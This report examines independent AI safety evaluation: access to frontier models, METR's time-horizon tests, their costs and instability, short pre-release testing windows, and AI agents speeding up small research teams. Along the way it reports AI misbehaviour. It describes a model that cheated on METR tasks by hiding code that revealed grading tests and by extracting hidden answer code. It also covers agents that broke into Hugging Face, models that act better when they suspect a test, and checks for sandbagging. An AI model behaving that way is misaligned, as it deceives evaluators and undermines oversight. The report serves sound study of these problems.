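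Groups can use open-weight models without negotiating access, and a compute pool can supply the chips to run them. However, these models lag behind the ones people worry about most. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in late 2024 and, using a different measure, about three months in October 2025. In mid-2026, it appeared to be about half a year based on Epoch's index. At the recent pace, the leading model changes three or four times in half a year.

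Open-weight models are even further behind the models that companies use internally than behind public ones. By October 2026, Anthropic had finished training three models that nobody outside the company could buy. An open-weight model that matches a public model from the spring may be close to a year behind the systems the developer uses for its own research.

How well results from open-weight models apply to closed models depends on the finding. If an open-weight model can carry out a dangerous task, the leading closed models probably can too, at least before their safeguards apply. If it fails, the closed models may still succeed. Findings that a model does or doesn't behave a certain way are harder to generalize, because behavior depends on how each developer trains its models. A study that finds deception in 10 percent of an open model's answers shows that such deception can occur and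 gives other researchers a way to look for it, but it doesn't show how often Claude or GPT-6 Astra deceives anyone.

Open-weight models are best for developing methods, which groups can apply to closed models once they get access. Open-weight models are also worth testing for their own sake, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

### Legal rights and safe harbor

Safety groups have almost no legal right to examine a frontier model. The US framework for reviewing models before release, Executive Order 14409, is voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). Blumenthal has proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act that would make independent auditing mandatory. European law goes further but mostly gives the power to examine models to officials. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and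 appoint independent experts to evaluate it, so a safety group could gain access if the Commission appointed it. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data, but only from the largest online platforms and search engines.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to what safety groups want. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree, with some exceptions, to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. That access includes the models' reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, and each company sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators.

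Researchers who test models without an agreement also risk losing their accounts or even being sued, because safety testing often involves trying to provoke harmful output, which companies' terms of service generally forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers for protection against both. They proposed a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith research that follows a company's rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical commitment not to suspend accounts for such research.

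Anyone with bad intentions could claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries such as universities could vouch for people in advance, or that companies could offer suspended researchers a fair appeal. Either option would take staff time, though much less than negotiating special access for each group. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, draws more on software security. It proposes standard flaw reports, company programs that accept a wide range of them, and a way to pass each report to other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

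Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. The 2024 paper notes that OpenAI, after seeing an early draft, extended its existing protection for security research to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained unclear. Signatories of the EU code also promise not to retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or publications, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. But this promise covers evaluators to whom a company has given access under the code, so it does less for an outside researcher with an ordinary account, who needs a safe harbor most.

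### Why companies hold back

Anthropic was unusually open about its confidentiality concerns after METR's November report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic withheld details of what was driving the acceleration because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

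The second reason is serious, since METR was worried about faster development. But it is also convenient for the company, and readers can't tell how much each reason contributed. The redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and METR's team had some disagreements about the findings that are now hard for outsiders to settle. A paper by Chan (2026) on measuring how far AI automates AI research suggests a compromise in which companies share the most sensitive measurements only with auditors or governments.

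Security is a more credible reason to limit outside access, because each outside group that can use an unreleased model is another place where someone could steal that access. Companies also restrict dangerous models internally. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model mainly responsible and cut off its own researchers' access to it.

Companies mention staff time less often, but it probably explains many refusals. Someone has to set up access, answer the evaluators' questions and check drafts for secrets. The people who can do this would often otherwise be working on the company's own safety problems.

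Outsiders object most to the control companies have over publication. Companies can use non-disclosure agreements, redaction rights or a say over which questions to investigate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* concludes that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and what reaches the public. Terms can improve, however. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the terms of METR's access limit redactions to areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

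### What access costs a small group

A group that receives secrets has to protect them, and METR's experience in 2026 suggests how expensive that can be. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole an API key in March from a server that a researcher had set up outside METR's own systems. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 in credits, 600 times the most that OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered an applicant in 2025. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive.

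The theft went unnoticed partly because a developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived. The key also had no spending limit, and METR was used to heavy traffic from its own evaluations. The thieves consumed about $29,000 worth of credits a day, not much more than a heavy user at OpenAI consumes.

In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models began probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff into giving up credentials. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had used it. While METR worked out how far the attack had gone, it shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data.

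METR has since hired a security lead and plans to hire a full-time security engineer, besides buying more help from an outside firm. Those two positions would make up at least 4 percent of an organization with fewer than 50 staff. A group of 12 holding the same secrets would need much the same protection, but two security specialists would be a sixth of its staff. This is one reason deep access tends to go to a few larger groups.

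Confidentiality also takes up researchers' time. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. New employees practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and staff keep a log of slips and near misses.

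Some of these rules restrict the research. When colleagues outside a project can't see the transcripts, fewer people can catch its mistakes, and a small organization has few people to begin with. METR also tells staff to use only public information when they comment on AI companies. It asks them to avoid statements such as "no lab has anything close to this capability" except in official communications, because a denial can also reveal confidential information. As a result, the people who know most about unreleased models often can't correct public debate about them.

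### What investigators of an incident need to see

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. METR wants companies to log cases in which AI agents act against people's intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It says independent researchers should lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

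METR wants investigators to establish what happened and why. They would determine which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people, colluded or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also examine the cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behavior and whether the company's planned fixes would address it.

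To find out, investigators would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct events;
- interview employees;
- search the training data with automated classifiers to see how often similar behavior occurred.

For the most thorough investigations, METR adds experiments that remove parts of the training data and measure how the model's behavior changes. These would be expensive because they involve retraining a model, and only the developer could run them at full scale.

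The investigation of the Hugging Face attack fell well short of this. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) explains that they had agreed on seven questions on July 29, the day after METR published its proposal, and that OpenAI kept the right to redact their report. The report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report explicitly says otherwise.

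The scope of the work was a bigger limitation than the redactions. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation* on LessWrong noted that the investigators could not query the main model involved. One reader complained that the seven questions left out how and why the behavior had arisen, and that the investigators could examine only activity from July 7 to 13. According to Blumenthal, other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had apparently used the site for weeks, so the agreed window would have excluded much of that activity even if OpenAI had redacted nothing.

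OpenAI was more flexible about time. It had planned for two days but invited the team back twice when the first data proved inadequate. It also paid for about $400,000 of AI use to analyze the transcripts, which few safety groups could have afforded. Congressman Casar objected that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for releasing the information publicly.

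METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones first, so that the public gets the basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face report, published five weeks after OpenAI's admission, served that purpose. Investigating the cause would still require access to the training data.

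## Building and running tests in time for model releases

A safety group with access to a new model still needs a test that is ready to run. Building one takes experts and, for difficult tasks, thousands of hours of paid human work. Running the test takes compute, but testers usually have too little time before a release.

### The steps of an evaluation

METR has described its time horizon evaluation from start to finish. For its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR wanted to know whether the model could carry out any of three threat models, which are scenarios of serious harm. Staging such a scenario would be dangerous, so METR measured the model's ability to finish long technical tasks without help, which the scenarios would probably require.

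Next, experts write the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task should include everything needed to complete it, and a program should be able to check whether the result is right.

Then someone has to check the tasks. The first version of the evaluation, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, which has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, so it dropped or changed 40 percent of the original tasks within a year, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat.

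To get human baselines, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and try to finish as quickly as possible. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes four hours and another takes nine, the task counts as six hours long.

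All of this can happen before a new model arrives. Once it does, METR's staff set up access, see how the model behaves on a small set of practice tasks and choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. They then run the model six times on each task. These roughly 1,000 runs should take only a day, but METR often has to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. METR looks for cheating using AI models, keyword searches and its staff's own checks, and several people review the flagged runs. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

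METR then turns the results into a time horizon. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people need:

*probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^slope)*

A model's probability of success is one half on a task exactly as long as its time horizon, and the slope sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it usually finishes them several times faster than the person would.

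METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. When METR tests a model before release, the developer may have to approve the text before METR can publish it.

| Step | What it mostly takes | Possible before the model arrives? |
|---|---|---|
| Define the risk | Experts | Yes |
| Write tasks | Experts | Yes |
| Check tasks | Experts and trial runs | Mostly, though new models expose new flaws |
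| Obtain human baselines | Skilled contractors, money and weeks of calendar time | Yes |
| Set up the model and its tools | Engineers | No |
| Run the model | Compute, for about a day if nothing breaks | No |
| Look for cheating | Human reviewers, with help from AI | No |
| Interpret and publish | Experts, and sometimes the developer's approval | No |

### Why METR's estimates became unstable

METR can locate the 50 percent point precisely only if it has enough tasks that the model usually fails. By January 2026, it was running out of such tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the newest models could already do many of those. In a progress report covering that winter, METR called the expanded suite "nearly saturated".

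Suppose the slope is 1 and all 31 long tasks take a person exactly eight hours. A model with a time horizon of 16 hours would pass about 67 percent of them, and a model with a horizon of 32 hours would pass 80 percent. But luck in which tasks METR chose could shift either result by around 15 points, so METR could easily fail to tell the two models apart. Running each task more often would reduce the noise from individual attempts, but not the error from having so few tasks.

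METR's margins of error are similarly wide. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The human baselines for long tasks are also weak. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are twice as long as they should be, the time horizons of the strongest models will be too long by roughly the same factor. The first version of the suite had only 14 long tasks, but METR had timed people on 6 of them. METR therefore made the suite harder mostly by adding tasks that had only estimated times.

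The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. With the new suite, METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. Among models released since 2023, the time horizon seemed to double every 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 days on the old one. Both figures are compatible with METR's margins of error, but forecasts that extend the two trends by several years would differ greatly.

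Cheating made this imprecision much worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its draft submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

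METR did not consider any of these numbers robust, but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. The conclusion may well be right. But METR had to rely on the developer's results because its own measurement failed, which makes outside testing less useful.

Human time may also be a poor measure of how difficult a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship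 was close to METR's assumption, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

METR replaced the suite in November 2026, in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. The new version adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks let METR measure stronger models again, but they also make it more expensive to find out how long people actually take.

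### What longer tasks cost

Suppose a group writes 20 tasks that each take a skilled person 40 hours, and pays three people $120 an hour to attempt each one:

*20 tasks × 40 hours × 3 people × $120 = $288,000*

That covers only the baselines, not writing the tasks or running the models. It also assumes that every attempt succeeds. METR averages only the successful times, so if a group did the same and a third of its attempts failed, it would need 90 attempts to get 60 usable times, at a cost of $432,000. Even without failures, ten contractors working full time would need six weeks.

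Doubling the length of the tasks doubles the cost. In METR's earlier results, time horizons doubled about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. A group that lengthened its tasks at that rate would pay $2.3 million for 20 baselines a year later, and each contractor would need eight weeks to finish a single task. Few skilled professionals can take eight weeks off for that, so the group could struggle to find enough contractors even if it had the money.

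A lack of money doesn't seem to explain why METR has so few measured times for the tasks it already had. At the same rate, paying three people to do each of the 26 unmeasured long tasks would cost about $75,000 if every task took the minimum of eight hours, or $150,000 if the average were 16. METR could probably afford either. Recruiting and managing people who can finish the tasks may be harder than paying them.

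A group pays for a baseline once, but it pays to run the tasks again for every new model, and these runs can be expensive. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős runs, in which models attempted difficult mathematics problems, cost $300 per problem in the run with a fixed budget and more than $220,000 across all attempts. If METR's 1,000 runs cost $300 each, one evaluation would cost $300,000, slightly more than the baselines in the example above. Seven evaluations a year, about one for each model that takes the lead, would cost $2.1 million. METR avoids much of this expense because it has free model access, but a new group would have to pay it.

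A group that can't afford long test runs may also underestimate what a model can do. When an ability is dangerous, underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens to finish its work, because a model that ran out might have succeeded with more.

### How long testers have before a release

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had the shortest documented testing period in 2026. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before the release, NPR reports. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but got only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

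This case may be extreme, but short notice seems common. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He expects the problem to get worse. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run a test it has already built, so 10 to 14 days is enough only if little goes wrong. That leaves no time to write new tasks if the model has an unexpected ability.

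METR had better access to GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, receiving it four weeks before release, which matches the 20 business days in the standard. Other testers apparently had less time, since press reports earlier in 2025 described shortened testing. Few cases have been published, and they involve different evaluators testing for different things, so it's hard to tell whether testing periods are getting shorter overall.

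The companies decide how long these testing periods last. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. If an evaluator refuses to test a model in four days, it loses access and the developer loses very little. Publishing the length of each testing period, as SecureBio did, at least lets readers judge how much weight to give a favorable result.

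Limited capacity, as well as short testing periods, can leave models untested. METR can test public models without waiting for a developer, but its time horizons page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models that have no time horizon. METR attributes such gaps to its limited capacity. The page's latest logged update is from May 2026. METR published nine model evaluation reports in 2025 but only two in the first nine months of 2026, according to the list in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The drop is partly because METR chose to move staff time to company-wide reviews that don't depend on a release date.

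### Ways to run more tests

Shared software is the most developed of the options. In 2023, METR built its own system for running tests, Vivaria, but it has since switched to Inspect, a free and widely used system from the UK AI Security Institute. Groups that use Inspect can run one another's tests with less rewriting, and none of them has to maintain a system alone.

Switching took some work because METR had to make sure that its results would remain comparable, so it ran five models on both systems. The time horizons stayed within the existing margins of error, but two models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on Vivaria, probably because its scaffold and prompts suited them slightly better. Two groups that test the same model on the same tasks may therefore get different scores if their scaffolds differ.

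METR has also released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests in the cloud, and says at least one government unit uses it. Reliable software may save a small group more time than extra chips would. METR's runs should take a day but often need restarting, so fewer breakdowns would shorten the slowest part of the process. Groups using Inspect or Hawk still need people to decide which tasks are worth running and to review suspicious results.

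Shared task libraries would spread the cost of writing tasks and getting baselines. If four groups split the $288,000 in the earlier example, each would pay $72,000. But tasks are useful only while models haven't seen the answers. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and it tests open-weight models only through providers that don't store the data. A public library would probably end up in the training data of later models. Sharing tasks among a few trusted groups avoids this, but one careless member could leak them and make them useless for everyone. Someone also has to pay for upkeep, which METR's revisions suggest is considerable.

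Groups can offer bounties to outsiders for help writing test tasks. In December 2023, METR offered to pay for ideas, detailed specifications and fully tested tasks, according to METR's *Updates*. A bounty can reach specialists whom a small group couldn't hire, and the group pays only for the submissions it wants. The time saved is limited because staff must still check every submission for unclear instructions, faulty scoring and ways to cheat. People who submit fully tested tasks have already done most of this work, so bounties for finished tasks are likely to help more than bounties for ideas.

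Running fewer tasks is the easiest way to save time. A frontier model passes most short tasks, and Fithian's analysis suggests that length is a poor predictor of difficulty for tasks under 30 minutes. If METR ran only the 31 long tasks from version 1.1, it would need 186 runs, at six per task, instead of about 1,000. Reviewers would have far fewer transcripts to check. Compute use would fall by less, since long tasks use the most. METR would still need some short tasks to compare new models with old ones and to notice when a strong model fails at something simple. It would also need more than 31 long tasks to get precise estimates.

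Better-chosen tasks could avoid some of the work of collecting human baselines. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, models must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing its source code. METR reports that current models can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Testers can presumably compare the new program with the original automatically, so they don't need a person to spend weeks on the task to find out whether a model succeeded. They would still need human completion times to place the result on METR's scale.

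METR has also tried a method that doesn't require very long tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The task can stay the same length as models improve, at least until it becomes trivial. But this was a pilot with a single task, and it compares one model with another, so a developer can't use it to determine whether either model is dangerous.

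Testing groups could also reuse each other's results. If the UK AI Security Institute has already tested a model's hacking skills, METR could spend its two weeks on something else, but it would need to know which version of the model the institute tested, with what scaffold, for how long and with how many safeguards switched off. Published reports often leave out these details. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now". AEF-1 would help because it includes questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. Confidentiality agreements may still prevent an institute from sharing the details, and if everyone relies on one result, an error in it is more likely to go unnoticed. A sensible compromise would be to repeat only the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

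### Whether test scores predict real behavior

Even a precise score may be a poor guide to how a model performs in ordinary use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart makes AI look far more capable than it is in real research, and that the gap is growing. In October 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents could complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those taking four to eight. Yet four months earlier, even METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol implied that the model would succeed on half of 11-hour tasks.

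Part of this discrepancy arises because METR measures task length by how long its contractors take, and they have never seen the project before. METR compares them to new hires and warns that its times are probably too long. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might take one of OpenAI's researchers two or three. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, while real research often has neither. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

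Naam is right that a 16-hour time horizon does not guarantee 16 hours of useful work. The stronger claim, that real progress is much slower than METR's chart suggests, is less certain. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent between March and October, which is not slow. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. Success rates vary widely with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models, and no single time horizon could capture that variation.

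METR's new suite addresses some of this criticism. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join UC Berkeley, welcomed the move toward more creative tests but said that a fuller understanding requires much more work, Newsroom America reports.

Tests of how a model chooses to behave have a more serious problem, because models often recognize a test. METR acknowledges that models can and do behave better when they think they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in a statement quoted by NPR that models now understand their situation so well that testers are less and less able to observe how they act when they think nobody is looking. Apollo Research, which also tested GPT-5.6 Sol early, found that the model mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer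 model may have been worse at recognizing tests, or it may have recognized them just as often without writing it down. We can't tell which from the count alone.

Evaluators don't claim that their tests make reliable predictions, but Stosz says the results are still among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who is skeptical about applying results outside the test setting, told NPR that they can still be very meaningful. He thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal of their own.

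METR has responded by relying less on artificial tests of behavior. Its Frontier Risk Report gave them little weight and relied instead on incidents from real use, including some that companies had reported to METR privately. METR is also considering highly realistic simulations, though it isn't sure they are feasible. Real incidents avoid the problem of models recognizing a test, but they come to light only after something has gone wrong, and an outside group usually hears about them only if the company chooses to share them.

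Tests of ability are more useful for deciding on a release because their main weakness is easier to allow for. Tidy tasks mostly make models look more capable than they are, so a model that can't break into a well-documented practice network is unlikely to break into a messy real one. This inference fails if the model didn't try. For GPT-5, METR had another AI system read the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and concluded that such underperformance was unlikely. The check depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting how the model approached the tasks.

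## Using AI systems to extend small teams

AI agents can do some of the work that safety groups don't have enough people for. They write code, run experiments and read far more text than a small staff could. The capacity this adds depends on how much of the work agents can take over and how much checking people still have to do.

### What agents already do

Writing code is the best-documented use. METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to get the same results alone. By that estimate, the staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on these tasks, depending on the person. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average. METR considers the figures a soft upper bound because the model's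 time estimates were usually longer than people's, and because staff used the agent for extras they would otherwise have skipped.

Agents can also generate test cases. In Petri, a free tool, one model puts another through simulated situations designed to bring out bad behavior. METR considers this kind of sampling the simpler part of studying how models choose to behave, because it doesn't settle how to handle models that recognize they are being tested.

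Evaluators may benefit most from AI that reads transcripts. METR already uses it to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on it too. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that a single task can take 100 million to 1 billion tokens. They built AI scanners that look for four flaws in a test: leaked answers, broken tools, tasks that a model can pass by guessing, and unclear instructions about answer format. The scanners found real problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people would probably have missed in random checks. They also missed some problems, and their accuracy varied with the benchmark and the model running the scanner.

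A mediocre scanner can still be useful because a group can easily run it on more transcripts. Suppose the group wants to rule out a flaw that affects 5 percent of transcripts. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a person who catches 80 percent of cases would have to read about 75 transcripts and find nothing. A scanner that catches only half would have to check about 120. These figures hold only if the scanner misses cases at random. If it always misses the same kind of flaw, running it on more transcripts won't help.

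### Two trials of automated research

Running a whole research project is harder than any of these tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known failings of language models to fix, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). For each failing, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one GPU and tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks. Then it tried again, drawing on the other agents' results. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.

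The agents' best method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failings. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failings, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

This comparison is biased toward the agents because the human researchers could not see their results and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. The total costs are also closer than the hourly rates, which were about $4 in API access for an agent and $150 for a researcher. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting GPUs, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. The agents are still much better value,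 because that $960 pays for about 150 tested methods instead of one untested idea.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set agents a less defined task. They took a research question from each of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days, $3,000 in API credits and GPU time to answer each one. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

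The agents did essentially all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in mainly to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, they added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and they finished with more than half of their API budget unspent.

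The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Still, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) provides similar evidence. Two AI reviewers rated five papers by autonomous agents fairly high on correctness, at 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5, but lower on novelty, at 3.0 and 2.2. Neither reviewer clearly recommended any of the papers for a conference's main track.

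The kind of task probably explains why Chen's and Kirgis's teams got opposite results, since both used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, in their main experiments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where experts can verify success, from "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about what a good result is. Chen's agents had a crisp target and got a score after each attempt, so they could try many bad ideas before finding a good one. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when to start over.

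People had already done much of the fuzzy work in Chen's trial by choosing the failings and validating the benchmarks. This mattered because improvements did not generalize when agents optimized for a single benchmark. The result is fairly good news for safety groups that specialize in testing, since a well-designed test now also gives agents a target. This approach helps less with independent review, where the main task is to judge whether a company's evidence supports its claims.

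### How much faster a team gets

If agents speed up only part of a team's work, the rest limits the overall gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)*

If AI agents do 60 percent of a team's work ten times as fast, the team works about 2.2 times as fast overall, because the other 40 percent takes as long as before. Even infinitely fast agents would only raise this to 2.5. Extending the agents to 80 percent of the work, at the same tenfold speed, would raise it to 3.6. A small team would therefore gain more from finding new tasks for agents than from making them faster at the tasks they already do.

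The share should be based on how long the work would take without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours, so agents help with 16 out of 20 hours of work, or 80 percent, and the speed-up is 2.5. It is easy to use the hours worked with AI by mistake, which would give a share of 50 percent and a speed-up of 1.6.

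Nobody has good values of p and s for a safety group, and asking staff is an unreliable way to estimate them. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. METR thinks newer models do save time, but it could not measure how much when it tried to repeat the trial, because too many developers declined to take part rather than work without AI (METR, 2026).

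### Whether checking becomes the new limit

The formula leaves out work that AI creates. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many code changes as in early 2025. The paper's main estimate attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI, though developers chose when to start using it.

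Human review did not keep up with the number of changes, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

Cutting human review does not seem to have caused the company problems so far. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Their measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. A safety group would take a bigger risk by doing the same. A software company can usually fix a bug when customers complain, but a safety group that wrongly concludes a model is safe may learn of its mistake only after the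 model has caused harm.

AI errors may also be harder to catch than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training rewards work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that few people would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. In one of Kirgis's runs, an agent saved an access token in the project's code repository. A similar mistake could be worse than a flawed experiment for a group that holds a developer's secrets.

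Checking time adds a term to the formula's denominator, measured as a share of the original hours. In the example with a 2.2-fold speed-up, if people spend one hour checking for every six hours of work that agents take over, the term is 0.1 and the speed-up falls to 1.8. If checking takes half as long as the original work did, the term is 0.3 and the speed-up falls to 1.3. Crisp tasks take less time to check, which is another reason to give agents those first.

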